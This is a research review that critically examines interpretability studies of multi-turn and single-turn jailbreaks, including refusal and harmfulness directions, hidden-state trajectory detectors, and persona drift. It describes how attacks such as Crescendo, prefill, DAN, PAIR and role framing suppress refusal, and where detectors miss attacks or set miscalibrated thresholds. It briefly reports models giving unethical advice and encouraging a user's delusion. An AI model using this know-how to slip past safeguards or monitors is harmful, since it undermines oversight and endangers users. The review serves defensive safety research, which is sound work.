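The paper is inconsistent about where the main effect occurs. Its abstract places the growing separation at the end-of-turn marker, but its methods section describes measuring harmfulness at the last token of the user's message. The difference matters because Zhao and colleagues found different signals at these two positions.

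### Why easier separation may not mean a stronger harm signal

The AUROC measures how well two groups separate, not how strong the harm signal is. Suppose direct harmful requests project to about 10 on the harmfulness direction, the last messages of attacks to about 4, and ordinary messages to between 0 and 1. The AUROC for attacks against ordinary messages would be 1, even though the attacks would produce less than half the signal of a direct request.

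Researchers would have to compare the projections themselves to show that an attack leaves the signal intact, either between the attack and a direct request for the same thing or between successful and failed attacks. The neutral-context condition contains such direct requests, but Husieva and Alvarez compare the conditions by AUROC. Their results are good evidence that some signal separates attacks from benign conversations, but much weaker evidence that the attacks do not suppress it.

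The AUROC could also rise over the turns because later messages state the harmful aim more openly, as Husieva and Alvarez note. Measuring the messages without their history at each stage would help to test this. If the AUROC rose just as much, the wording of the messages would be enough to explain the rise. But Husieva and Alvarez compare the context conditions only at the final turn.

At least for Crescendo, openly harmful user messages are unlikely to fully explain the rising harmfulness signal. In successful Crescendo conversations, Sheta and colleagues found that attackers rarely stated the final harmful request directly. But the model's own replies become more harmful as the attack proceeds, and the hidden state at the end of a user's message can depend on all the earlier replies, so the rising signal may partly reflect what the model has already written.

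The final-turn direction is also biased because the researchers computed it from last turns. It should work best on late turns even if harm is equally visible throughout, and its AUROC does increase the most. The AUROC also tends to rise for directions computed without any attack conversations, which is better evidence of a real trend. Computing a separate direction for each stage would give a fairer comparison.

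### Topic, punctuation and style

Only the training goals come in topic-matched pairs. The harmful test goals concern subjects such as weapons, fraud and hateful generalizations, while the benign ones include why Napoleon invaded Russia, how to cook a turkey and where to find the Hollywood Walk of Fame. As an attack approaches its goal, its subject moves further from anything in the benign conversations, and this alone could raise the AUROC.

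A few of the benign goals sound alarming, such as asking what "doxxing" means or how to deceive a goalkeeper in a video game, so spotting dangerous words would not give a perfect score. But there are too few of these to make up for the difference in topic between the benign and harmful goals.

The goals also differ in punctuation. Of the benign test goals, 47 of 50 end with a question mark, but only 10 of the 50 harmful ones do. Labeling every goal without a question mark as harmful would give an AUROC of 0.87. Harmfulness is read at the last token of the message, which is often the punctuation mark itself, so this difference could distort the results wherever the original goal is the last message, as in the neutral-context condition. The directions come from a different set of goals, so they may not respond to punctuation at all, but a control for it would be easy to add. These figures do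 not apply to the attack conversations, whose messages have their own wording.

In the multi-turn data, the harmful conversations are attacks and the benign ones are ordinary dialogues. A direction computed from them could therefore capture whether the user is steering the conversation rather than whether the request is harmful. This would explain why the directions vary so much between attacks. Researchers could separate harm from style by including conversations that use the same indirect, step-by-step approach to pursue harmless goals.

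### What the outcome direction can show about refusal

The claim that refusal separates from harmfulness depends on the outcome direction, which is only a proxy for refusal. An attack can fail without a refusal, for example if the model gives a vague answer or the attacker runs out of turns. Because the direction comes only from final turns, it also cannot show when a refusal signal fades. The results show that harmfulness and outcome are weakly related, but not that they move apart during the conversation.

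Husieva and Alvarez also report higher AUROCs for the harmfulness directions than for the outcome direction, and infer that refusal is less consistently represented. However, the harmfulness directions are tested on an easier task, separating attacks from ordinary conversations. The outcome direction is tested on separating successful attacks from failed ones, all with harmful goals, so it could score lower even if the refusal signal is strong.

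The weak cosine is also hard to interpret because the two directions come from different tokens. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the hidden states effectively vary in. At the marker just before the model's turn, which is at or next to the position Husieva and Alvarez use for outcomes, the number was 10.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. At tokens within the text, it was more than 35 and 33, respectively.

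With so little variation at the marker, a direction for a message's content is unlikely to line up with one for the model's decision. In OLMo-3, even moral directions that should have overlapped scored only 0.40 to 0.47 at this position, while matched random directions could reach 0.557. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the structure of these models favors near-right angles between content and decision. A weak cosine is therefore likely whether or not harm affects refusal.

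How distinct the two signals look also depends on the model and the layer where researchers measure them. *HARC* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and least similar between layers 20 and 28. Qwen2.5-7B has no such peak in its middle layers, and the cosine similarity between the two directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers.

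Some of the variation in the outcome direction may come from the particular models tested. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 models of 1 billion parameters the same safety training and measured how often each failed to refuse individual jailbreak prompts. The correlation in weaknesses was 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run and 0.811 between models that shared only the pretraining data. The study used single-turn prompts and much smaller models, but the results suggest that an outcome direction partly reflects which attacks work on one model.

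### Single-turn attacks suppress different signals

An attack can leave the harm signal unchanged. In a prefill attack, the attacker starts the model's reply with a few words of agreement and lets the model continue. These words come after the prompt, so they cannot alter the hidden states already computed for the prompt. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that prefilling cut the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 100% to 3%. A probe's harm scores averaged 0.975 for the requests the model answered under attack, about the same as for requests it refused without the attack.

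Even here, harm and refusal remained connected. With a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 requests and answered the rest. The refused requests tended to have higher harm scores, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 depending on the layer. The harm signal seemed to make refusal more likely, but a strong enough attack could override it.

Attacks that change the prompt can alter either signal or both. *HARC* compares three of them on Llama-3.1-8B, with directions computed from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. DAN asks the model to play a character without restrictions, PAIR repeatedly rewrites the request until it works, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. For successful attacks at layer 27, the readings before the model began its reply were:

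| Attack | Harmfulness | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | High |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Only DAN fits the view that harmfulness stays visible while refusal disappears. PAIR shows the opposite pattern, with a high refusal signal and a harmfulness signal lower than that of benign prompts. The model still complied, which is hard to reconcile with any account in which the refusal signal decides the outcome. *HARC* states elsewhere that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but its own PAIR result contradicts this.

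The contrast is less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where DAN and PAIR have moderate to high readings on both directions, though CodeAttack still looks much like a benign prompt. None of the three is an escalation attack, so the comparison doesn't show which pattern Crescendo, ActorAttack or X-Teaming would follow. It does make it seem less likely that they would all follow the same one.

*HARC* also measures harmfulness and refusal in the model's replies. With DAN and PAIR, both readings are high again once the model is writing, close to those for other harmful text. CodeAttack's readings rise less but still differ from those for benign replies. So a model can produce hidden states typical of harmful text even when the prompt did not register as harmful. However, the researchers took each reading at the token where that type of attack scored highest, so the results don't show that the signal lasts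 beyond some point in the reply.

If jailbreaks exploit a gap between the two signals, training a model to activate them together should make it more robust. After this training, the average success rate of four attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 43.0% to 9.2%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced it to 15.7%, which suggests that much of the improvement did not depend on linking the signals. The linked model also refused only 3.5% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 23.9% after ordinary refusal training. CodeAttack's success rate fell only from 35% to 29%, probably because its prompts barely activate either signal, leaving little for the training to link.

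## The view that the refusal signal drops early and stays low

On this view, an escalation attack weakens the model's refusal signal near the start of the conversation, and the signal stays weak afterward. Husieva and Alvarez used only a proxy for refusal, computed from the last turns of successful and failed attacks. Li and colleagues followed the method of Arditi and colleagues more directly, projecting the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct onto the refusal direction at successive turns of their own multi-turn attack.

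### The readings at each turn

When a user makes a harmful request directly, the projection peaks around layer 12 of the model's 32 layers. In the multi-turn conversations it stays low throughout the network. At the final layer, Li and colleagues report these values:

| Input | Projection | Fall from the row above | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 2.35 | | |
| Turn 1 | 0.13 | 2.22 | 94% |
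| Turn 2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Turn 3 | −0.0081 | 0.088 | 4% |

The researchers describe this as a monotonic decay, and each reading is lower than the one before, but about 94% of the fall (2.22 of 2.36) comes at the first step. The later falls are so small that variation between conversations could explain them, and the researchers give no ranges for these figures.

The direct request is also a separate prompt, outside the conversation, that serves as a reference point. Within the conversation, the refusal signal starts low, at 0.13, and changes very little.

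The negative value at turn 3 also doesn't mean that the model has crossed from refusing to complying, because zero is only the origin of the measurement. To locate a boundary, the researchers would need the typical projections of harmless requests at the same layer, which they don't report.

Other attacks lower the signal less, and the projection stays clearly positive even in the strongest ActorAttack and X-Teaming conversations. These two attacks still succeed against the same model 79% and 85.5% of the time, respectively, compared with 89% for the attack that brings the projection close to zero. Either a partial reduction is usually enough for an attack to succeed, or the final-layer projection leaves out much of what determines whether the model complies.

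### Whether earlier replies cause the drop

Li and colleagues attribute the decay to the model's own compliant replies, each of which becomes part of the context for the next turn and makes further compliance more likely. This is plausible in general, because language models often continue a pattern in their earlier replies even when instructed not to.

But it cannot easily explain the first drop. In the researchers' formal description, the model answers each message using the history up to the previous turn. At turn 1 that history contains no exchanges, so the model has no earlier reply of its own to build on.

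The paper gives 0.13 as the projection "after the first interaction turn" but does not specify the token used for the measurement. It could be the end of the user's message, before any model reply, or a point after the model's first reply, which had no earlier replies to influence it.

The message at turn 1 rewords the direct request and gives the model a role to play. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the numbers much better. They argue that this initial framing moves the model across the boundary in a single step, and they conclude that an attack need not wear refusal down gradually.

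They also suggest that each turn adds evidence that moves the model a little further from refusal. By their figures, nearly all of that evidence would have to come from the first message.

A more specific proposal is that the name of the character the model is asked to play triggers the change. The researchers report sharp peaks at the tokens of such names, but they describe the quantity that peaks in three different ways: as the similarity between the prompt and the generated tokens, as the mutual information between those two (how much one reveals about the other), and as the mutual information between hidden states and whether the model complied. The last two measure quite different relationships. None of the three shows that removing the name would bring the refusal signal back.

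Earlier replies could still help keep the signal low once it has fallen. In separate tests, Li and colleagues found that altering the history changes how often the model complies. They also replaced any refusals in the history with harmless text before the next turn, so the readings at turns 2 and 3 come from conversations in which the model never appears to have refused. This may be part of why the readings stay low.

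### Role framing in a single prompt

If framing causes the first drop, a role-play prompt should lower the refusal signal even without earlier turns. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested this in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They placed harmful requests inside four role-play settings without changing the requests. They also wrote a harmless counterpart to each request, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output, and placed it in the same settings.

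They then took the difference in means between the harmful and harmless versions, once without role-play (r) and once with it (δ). The score is the part of δ that lies along r, as a share of r's length:

score = (δ · r) / (r · r).

If r is (3, 4) and δ is (1, 0.5), the score is 5 / 25 = 0.2, so a fifth of the original difference remains along that direction. A score near 1 means that role-play has barely affected this difference.

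The researchers calculated this score separately at the tokens of the request and at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. These are the averages for the later layers of the three models in which some requests still met with refusal under role-play:

| Outcome under role-play | Score at the request | Score at the start of the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Model stopped refusing | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
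| Model still refused | | 0.26 to 0.30 |

So role framing alone can remove most of the refusal signal just before the reply, while the request still looks clearly different from its harmless counterpart. The refusal signal can therefore drop early without the model representing the request as harmless.

In the second row, the signal fell by about 70% even though the model kept refusing. This weakens the view that the drop explains compliance, because a large early fall is evidently not enough by itself to make a model comply. The signal was weaker still, though, when the model did comply.

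For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain requests came with a short system message and the role-play versions did not, which could have contributed to the drop. Gemma's template does not allow system messages, so neither version had one, but Gemma showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the assistant's turn.

The opposite test adds an earlier reply but leaves the harmful request unchanged. *ALTSTEER* (2026) put a benign question on a related topic, and the model's answer to it, before each harmful request. A refusal-related score at the last token was still high enough to trigger the paper's safety mechanism for 89.5% of requests, down from 93.0% without the added exchange.

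This test is mild because it uses a single harmless exchange, and a score could fall somewhat without dropping below the threshold. The two kinds of experiment also use different measures. Together, they still suggest that the signal falls a great deal with framing alone and hardly at all with a previous reply alone. Measuring Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the first message with only the role, and then with only the rewording, would show which matters more in the conversations Li and colleagues studied.

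### What a low refusal reading can mean

The refusal projection can be low without an attack. A model about to explain how to bake bread has no reason to refuse, so its projection should be low too. Li and colleagues give no readings from benign conversations, so a value of 0.13 may show little more than that the model is about to answer.

The low refusal signal is therefore compatible with both of the previous views. The model might represent the message as harmful but fail to refuse, or it might represent the reworded message as harmless. Measuring the harmfulness signal at the same turns would help distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers tracked only refusal.

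The signal may also persist in places they didn't measure. Hu and colleagues copied individual hidden states from harmful prompts into matching harmless ones and checked which copies made the model refuse. Across 40 pairs of prompts, the effect was strongest in the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. It weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one.

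This earlier signal is less certain to survive role framing. Unlike the words added in a prefill attack, a role that comes before the request can change the request's hidden states, because the model processes the request with the role already in context.

The peak for direct requests is around layer 12. *HARC* reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around that layer in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, so a drop there could reflect a loss of either signal. A low reading in a later layer is easier to attribute to refusal.

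All of these turn-by-turn projections come from one 8-billion-parameter model, so the same early drop may not occur in others.

### The paths in the t-SNE picture

Li and colleagues also plotted the final-layer hidden states in two dimensions. Conversations from their own attack jump from the region of refused requests to the region of answered ones, then take small steps within it. ActorAttack and X-Teaming conversations make shorter moves back and forth near the boundary, repeatedly approaching the refusal region.

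The picture uses t-SNE, which converts the distances between hidden states into probabilities that two points are neighbors. It then arranges the points on the page so that their distances give similar probabilities. This often reveals real clusters, but it does not preserve the sizes of the gaps between them.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that adding the same amount to every squared distance between points doesn't change which pictures t-SNE can produce. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and points in different clusters are 3 units apart. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances, 1 and 9, makes the distances about 31.6 and 31.8. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE can still produce exactly the same picture. The paper also proved that tiny changes in the distances can produce completely different pictures.

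These results show what can happen, and they don't show that this plot is wrong. But they make it risky to compare the "large" jump of one attack with the "shorter" moves of another. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) repeats the standard advice not to read distances between t-SNE clusters as distances in the original space, and finds that researchers commonly do so anyway.

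The large first jump is also supported by the projections, which change most at that point and do not depend on t-SNE. The back-and-forth movement of the other two attacks is less certain. Distances in the full 4,096 dimensions would test it better and are easy to compute.

### Abrupt changes in other conversations

Tests of larger models give some behavioral evidence that the opening message can matter more than gradual pressure. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran 15 attack conversations of up to ten rounds against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four succeeded, three in the first round and one in the second after the attacker reframed a request the model had just refused. In the conversations that failed, the models tended to settle into refusal by rounds 6 to 10.

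Owiredu-Ashley warns that the sample is too small to support a general claim. The attacking model had also learned from single-turn examples and tended to lose track of its goal in long conversations, which would favor early successes. The three target models are closed, so their hidden states aren't available to check whether a refusal signal fell at the same time.

A student's exploratory experiment found abrupt changes much later in the conversation. It used 26 dialogues of 50 turns each with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In 14, the model was told never to use contractions, and the other 12 were attempts to get past its safety training. The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues. In 20 of those the change was sharp, most often around turn 10.

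This evidence is weak because it comes from only 26 dialogues and one model. The student recorded hidden states at every fifth turn from 5 to 30, so a shift that took three or four turns would look like a jump. All 12 safety dialogues ended in failure, so there are none in which the model resisted. The experiment's directions also separate following an instruction from breaking it, so they can't be compared directly with the refusal direction.

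If the result holds up, though, a sudden change does not have to come from the opening message. A model can follow a trivial rule about contractions for several turns and then suddenly stop, even when no new role or rewording explains the change.

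## The view that the path of the internal state matters more than its position

On this view, an attack shows in how the hidden state moves between turns, whereas the views covered so far depend on where it lies at a given turn. Each turn may look ordinary alone, but the attacker has to build trust, change course and escalate, and each change moves the hidden state. Kulkarni calls this movement "adversarial restlessness" and argues that the total distance the state travels reveals the attack, whatever the direction.

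*NeuroFilter* also measures movement between turns, but counts only movement along one learned direction. These two measures can disagree about the same conversation.

### Step size, path length and velocity

Let h_t be the hidden state at turn t, always at the same layer and token position. The activation velocity is this turn's state minus the last one's:

v_t = h_t − h_{t−1}.

The step size is the length of this vector, ‖v_t‖. The cumulative path length is the sum of all the steps so far:

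C_t = ‖v_2‖ + ‖v_3‖ + … + ‖v_t‖.

Suppose two conversations of three turns start at the same point and end at the same point:

| | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | (0, 0), (3, 4), (6, 8) | (0, 0), (12, 0), (6, 8) |
| Velocities | (3, 4), (3, 4) | (12, 0), (−6, 8) |
| Step sizes | 5, 5 | 12, 10 |
| Path length | 10 | 22 |
| Distance from start to end | 10 | 10 |

A probe that reads only the final state cannot tell these conversations apart, but B's path is more than twice as long as A's.

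Now project the velocities onto the direction w = (0, 1), which simply picks out the second number. A's velocities give 4 and 4, and B's give 0 and 8. Both add up to 8. The totals always match when the endpoints do, because the states in between cancel out:

(h_2 − h_1) · w + (h_3 − h_2) · w = (h_3 − h_1) · w.

Adding up projected velocities therefore gives only the net movement from start to end. A detour lengthens the path but doesn't change this sum.

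A different weakness of path length is that it can never fall. Ten turns with steps of 3 between them give a path length of 27, while four turns with steps of 6 give only 18.

### Kulkarni's five features

At each user turn, Kulkarni computes five numbers:

- the step size
- the cosine similarity between this turn's state and the last one's
- the path length so far
- the change in step size since the previous turn
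- the average step size so far

A classifier made of decision trees receives these numbers and the full hidden state. It flags a conversation if any turn scores above 0.5.

Qwen3-235B, a large open model, generated 1,125 conversations for training and 797 for testing. The classifier detected 76.2% of the test attacks from Gemma 3 27B's hidden states alone. With the five numbers added, it detected 93.8% and wrongly flagged 3.5% of benign conversations. Kulkarni then trained a separate detector for each of four models with 24 to 70 billion parameters, and these detected 89% to 96% of attacks.

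The rise from 76.2% to 93.8% is the best evidence for this view, but it may exaggerate the advantage of path over position. Decision trees split on one number at a time, and information about position is probably spread across many of the hidden state's 5,376 numbers, so the five features are much easier for them to use. A linear probe on the hidden state would be a fairer comparison.

Detectors trained only on these artificial conversations flagged almost every benign real one, so Kulkarni added training data from two other sources. One was LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chats, and the other was SafeDialBench, a benchmark of multi-turn attacks. The best detector, for Qwen 2.5 32B, then caught 89.4% of attacks in a combined test set, with a reported false-alarm rate of 2.4%. Its results varied greatly by source:

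| Source | Attacks | Detected | Benign conversations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 597 | 95.5% | 200 | 2.0% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 166 | 55.3% | 634 | 5.4% |
| SafeDialBench | 200 | 100% | 0 | |

Only 17% of the attacks come from real chats, and the detector catches little more than half of those. The false-alarm rates in the table average about 4.6%, nearly twice the reported overall rate.

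SafeDialBench contains no benign conversations, so a detector could score 100% on it just by recognizing the benchmark's style. When Kulkarni left SafeDialBench out of the training data, detection on it fell to 0%, which is consistent with the detector having relied on that style.

When the detectors used the five measures of movement without the hidden state, they still caught 87% to 93% of attacks but wrongly flagged 57% to 74% of benign conversations. They needed the hidden state itself to tell the two apart, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that path matters more than position.

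The hidden states add information that is hard to get from the words alone. A classifier trained on word frequencies caught 95.1% of attacks but wrongly flagged 58.6% of benign conversations.

The movement features also transferred poorly between models. Kulkarni measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Classifiers using only the five movement features scored 62.7% to 73.1% on the model they were trained on, but averaged 50.4% on the others. This may be because hidden states differ in scale between models, so a large step in one model may be a small one in another.

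None of these results shows whether a longer path makes an attack more likely to succeed. In the artificial data, Qwen3-235B wrote both sides of the conversation, and the four models only processed the finished text. Kulkarni did not test whether the four models would have complied. In the LMSYS data, the attack labels come from a moderation filter that checks each message, so a single offensive message can count as an attack without any escalation.

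### What else can lengthen a path

A change of topic moves the hidden state, and a longer input can too. Every extra turn adds to the path length. If the attacks have more topic changes, longer inputs or more turns than the benign conversations, a detector can tell them apart without responding to the attack itself.

The clearest example is Ozmen and Majumdar's *PsychoPass*, whose paths describe the text of the conversation, not the target model's hidden states. Its classifiers separated successful Crescendo attacks from failed ones mostly by the number of turns. Removing the turn count from the input made no difference, because the classifiers used path length instead. Ozmen and Majumdar estimate that conversation length accounted for about 95% of the squared separation between the two groups.

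The signal was weaker when conversations were compared at equal length, but it appeared early, with an AUROC of 0.61 from the first two turns alone. However, this result comes from unusually slow attacks, because the researchers excluded conversations that ended before the sixth turn, which lowered the share of successful attacks from 69.6% to 21.9%.

Word frequencies worked about as well as an embedding model for describing each message, so the signal does not seem to depend on a sophisticated representation of the text. A study of hidden-state paths should therefore show that they add information beyond what the path of the text provides.

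Kulkarni also removed the turn number from the classifier's input, and detection improved by 1.2 percentage points. But the five remaining features include the path length and the average step size. Dividing the path length by the average step size gives the number of steps, so the classifier could still use the turn number indirectly. Kulkarni also limited inputs to 4,096 tokens, but attacks and benign conversations could still differ in length within that limit.

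Topic is harder to control for. Many of Kulkarni's benign conversations deal with security and hacking, so sensitive vocabulary alone should not be enough to identify the attacks. But the instructions for writing attacks required a gradual shift from useful questions to a harmful goal, while the benign instructions required no comparable shift. One attack, for example, moves from late deliveries to falsified shipping documents. Testing the detector on benign conversations that change subject just as much would show whether it responds to attacks or to changes of subject.

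The difference in movement between attacks and benign conversations is much smaller in real chats. In the artificial data, movement in attacks spiked to between 2 and 14 times the benign level, compared with 1.3 to 1.9 times in the LMSYS chats. Detection was worst in real chats with more than 20 turns, at 31% to 42%. Kulkarni suggests that long benign conversations accumulate so much movement that attacks stand out less.

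Sheta and colleagues found that artificial benign data also made their gradient-based detector look better than it was. The artificial conversations were short and covered subjects such as cooking and travel, so they were easy to tell apart from attacks. For a more realistic test, they used real chats with a spread of lengths similar to that of their human-written attacks.

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, controlled for topic by matching attacks with benign conversations on the same subjects. Their detector converts the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B into a risk score at each turn and keeps a running total:

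G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + Λ_t − κ).

Here Λ_t is the risk score on a log-odds scale, and κ is its average in benign conversations. Subtracting κ keeps the total near zero in a typical benign conversation, however long it lasts. If three turns score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 above the benign average, the total reaches 2.1, even though no single score is very high.

The detector reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on three benchmarks and flagged the attack, on average, a little over one turn before the model complied. This is good evidence that the history of a conversation contains a useful signal beyond its topic. However, the running total adds up risk scores and does not measure how far the hidden state has traveled.

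### Net movement along one direction

In *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto study attempts to make an assistant disclose private information. In one scenario, the assistant is allowed to tell an insurance agent about a patient's latest hospital visit but not about the rest of the patient's medical history. A general harmfulness probe never exceeded 65% accuracy on single requests of this kind. The learned directions for privacy violations in two scenarios were nearly perpendicular. These results therefore concern violations of particular privacy rules and may not apply to harmful requests in general.

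Das and Fioretto train a linear probe on the velocities, which are the changes in internal state from one turn to the next, then add up each turn's projection onto the probe's learned direction. The intermediate states cancel in this sum, so it measures net displacement along that direction. Das and Fioretto acknowledge that it does not preserve the full path.

The insurance test used 80 conversations of 20 turns each, half of them for training. Attacks and benign conversations had the same number of turns, so the detector could not tell them apart by counting turns. In three models, it caught every attack by the third turn, with few false alarms. When the attacker used other methods, including Crescendo, to seek the same information, the detector took up to seven turns to catch every attack. Setting the alarm threshold to zero reduced that maximum to five.

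Das and Fioretto also tested "mosaic" attacks, which split a forbidden request into questions that look harmless one by one. They divided 450 attacks and 450 benign conversations between training and testing. Accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%.

Das and Fioretto then compared their velocity probe with one trained directly on the displacement from the start of the conversation, and the two performed similarly. The velocity probe raised one false alarm in the insurance test and caught every Crescendo attack, while the displacement probe made no errors in the insurance test but missed two Crescendo attacks. Das and Fioretto call this comparison preliminary, and the small differences give little reason to prefer velocity.

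Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, used a similar sum to monitor agents that can use software tools. They measured movement from the hidden state after the system prompt, the operator's initial instructions to the model. Conversations with the same system prompt therefore start at the same point, so ranking them by net movement along a direction gives the same order as ranking them by current position along it.

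Their results also show that ordinary movement can hide an attack. In one benchmark, only about a quarter of the steps in an attacked conversation showed any sign of the attack. Across six models, the simple sum separated attacked conversations from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.71.

The researchers then adjusted the direction to ignore the average benign movement and the main ways benign movement varies. This raised the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.98. In the model they examined more closely, the average benign movement mostly reflected how far the conversation had progressed, and the largest variations around that average reflected the difference between user messages and tool outputs. This is the most direct control for ordinary drift among these studies, though the data come from agents carrying out tasks.

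### Drift along the Assistant Axis

A model can also drift away from its usual character without any attack. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 characters, from editors to ghosts. They averaged each reply's hidden states over its tokens. The Assistant Axis is the average for the model's normal replies minus the average for replies in which it fully played a character.

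This axis measures persona and is distinct from the harmfulness and refusal directions. A low reading means the model is behaving less like its usual assistant character, but the new character may be harmless. Models had similar readings when playing an angel or a demon, but gave more harmful replies as the demon.

The researchers studied drift by simulating conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model as the user. They averaged the projection over all the tokens in each reply. Conversations about coding and writing stayed near the assistant end of the axis, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI drifted away from that end. This happened in all three models without any attempt at a jailbreak, so a large drift alone is not a sign of an attack.

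A numerical representation of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. If so, the path itself has little effect on where the model goes next. But the user's message also depends on the conversation so far, so an analysis that included the model's previous position would test this conclusion more directly.

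In one conversation, a role-play jailbreak moved Qwen 3 32B's internal state far from the assistant end, and the model began giving unethical advice. Practical questions and requests for explanations then brought the state back. The model refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs.

Other evidence suggests that earlier behavior can have a lasting effect. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested three model families on six datasets and found that the persistence of a behavior correlated strongly with how similar successive hidden states were. They call this a "geometric trap". The two findings may be compatible if users keep sending similar messages, because the hidden state would then stay in the same region even without momentum.

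Lu and colleagues also tested whether drift predicts harmful replies. They created 2,750 opening turns by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, and followed each opening with 440 different harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered the second question harmfully. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, so the first reply's position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The test used position after a single turn, so it doesn't show whether the length of a path is linked to harm.

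The researchers then limited the drift with a method called activation capping. If v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection they allow, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

If τ is 5, a state with a projection of 3 moves along the axis to 5, while a state with a projection of 7 doesn't change. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-play data and applied the cap at every token, in several neighboring layers at once.

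In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping reduced harmful replies to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new prompts.

Capping also prevented harmful replies in a few longer conversations, including one in which the model had encouraged a user's delusions. The researchers did not test it against Crescendo, ActorAttack or X-Teaming. Because capping is an intervention, it gives better evidence about cause than a correlation would. But its formula uses only the current position, so two conversations that reach the same hidden state by different paths receive the same correction.

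## Does the final request land in a benign region?

The four views differ first on the last message of a successful attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model still represents the conversation as benign at that point, because no request is openly harmful. Husieva and Alvarez find that attacks are much easier to tell from benign conversations in later turns than at the start. Both claims can be true of the same conversations.

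### Separable and still below the threshold

Suppose researchers have a harmfulness direction computed from single prompts, and a score of 2 is the threshold that best divides direct harmful requests from ordinary ones. They then score three attacks and three benign conversations at two different turns:

| | Attacks | Benign conversations | AUROC | Attacks above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0.4, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.3, 0.8, 1.2 | 5/9 | 0 of 3 |
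| Turn 5 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0 of 3 |

At turn 1 the attack scores higher than the benign conversation in five of the nine possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.56, which is barely better than guessing. At turn 5 it scores higher in all nine, an AUROC of 1. But every attack still scores below the threshold of 2, so a detector designed for single prompts would miss all three at both turns.

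The AUROC also doesn't show which group's scores changed. Here the average attack score rises from 0.8 to 1.4, while the average benign score falls from 0.77 to 0.3. If the attacks had kept their turn 1 scores and only the benign scores had fallen, the AUROC would still have reached 8/9.

Real detectors can behave like this. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals on twelve families of single-prompt jailbreaks. One of them, MTK, compares a prompt at each layer with its nearest neighbors in a bank of benign and malicious reference prompts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MTK separated one attack family from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.918, but with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it detected only 1 of the family's 500 attacks.

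On Llama-2, detection of the same family rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Most of the attacks had scored just below the threshold, so lowering it slightly was enough to detect them.

### Which benign inputs set the boundary

Researchers need examples of harmless inputs to draw that line. Clean, single instructions are the easiest to get, but they poorly represent what people actually type. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of curated harmless instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these prompts, depending on the model. A linear probe, which is closer to the directions used in research on escalation attacks, flagged between 12.4% and 19.8%.

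When the researchers reset the thresholds using real prompts, the Llama-2 linear probe's average detection rate across the twelve attack families fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. The model's hidden states were the same in both tests, so about a quarter of the attacks moved into the "benign region" only because the researchers had changed their sample of benign prompts.

The problem can be worse with conversations. Sheta and colleagues used their gradient-based detector to compare human-written attacks with two sets of benign conversations, scoring three user messages at a time. The AUROC was 0.98 against 183 artificial conversations but 0.76 against 2,000 real ones. The threshold that worked best on the artificial set flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations and 90.9% of the real ones.

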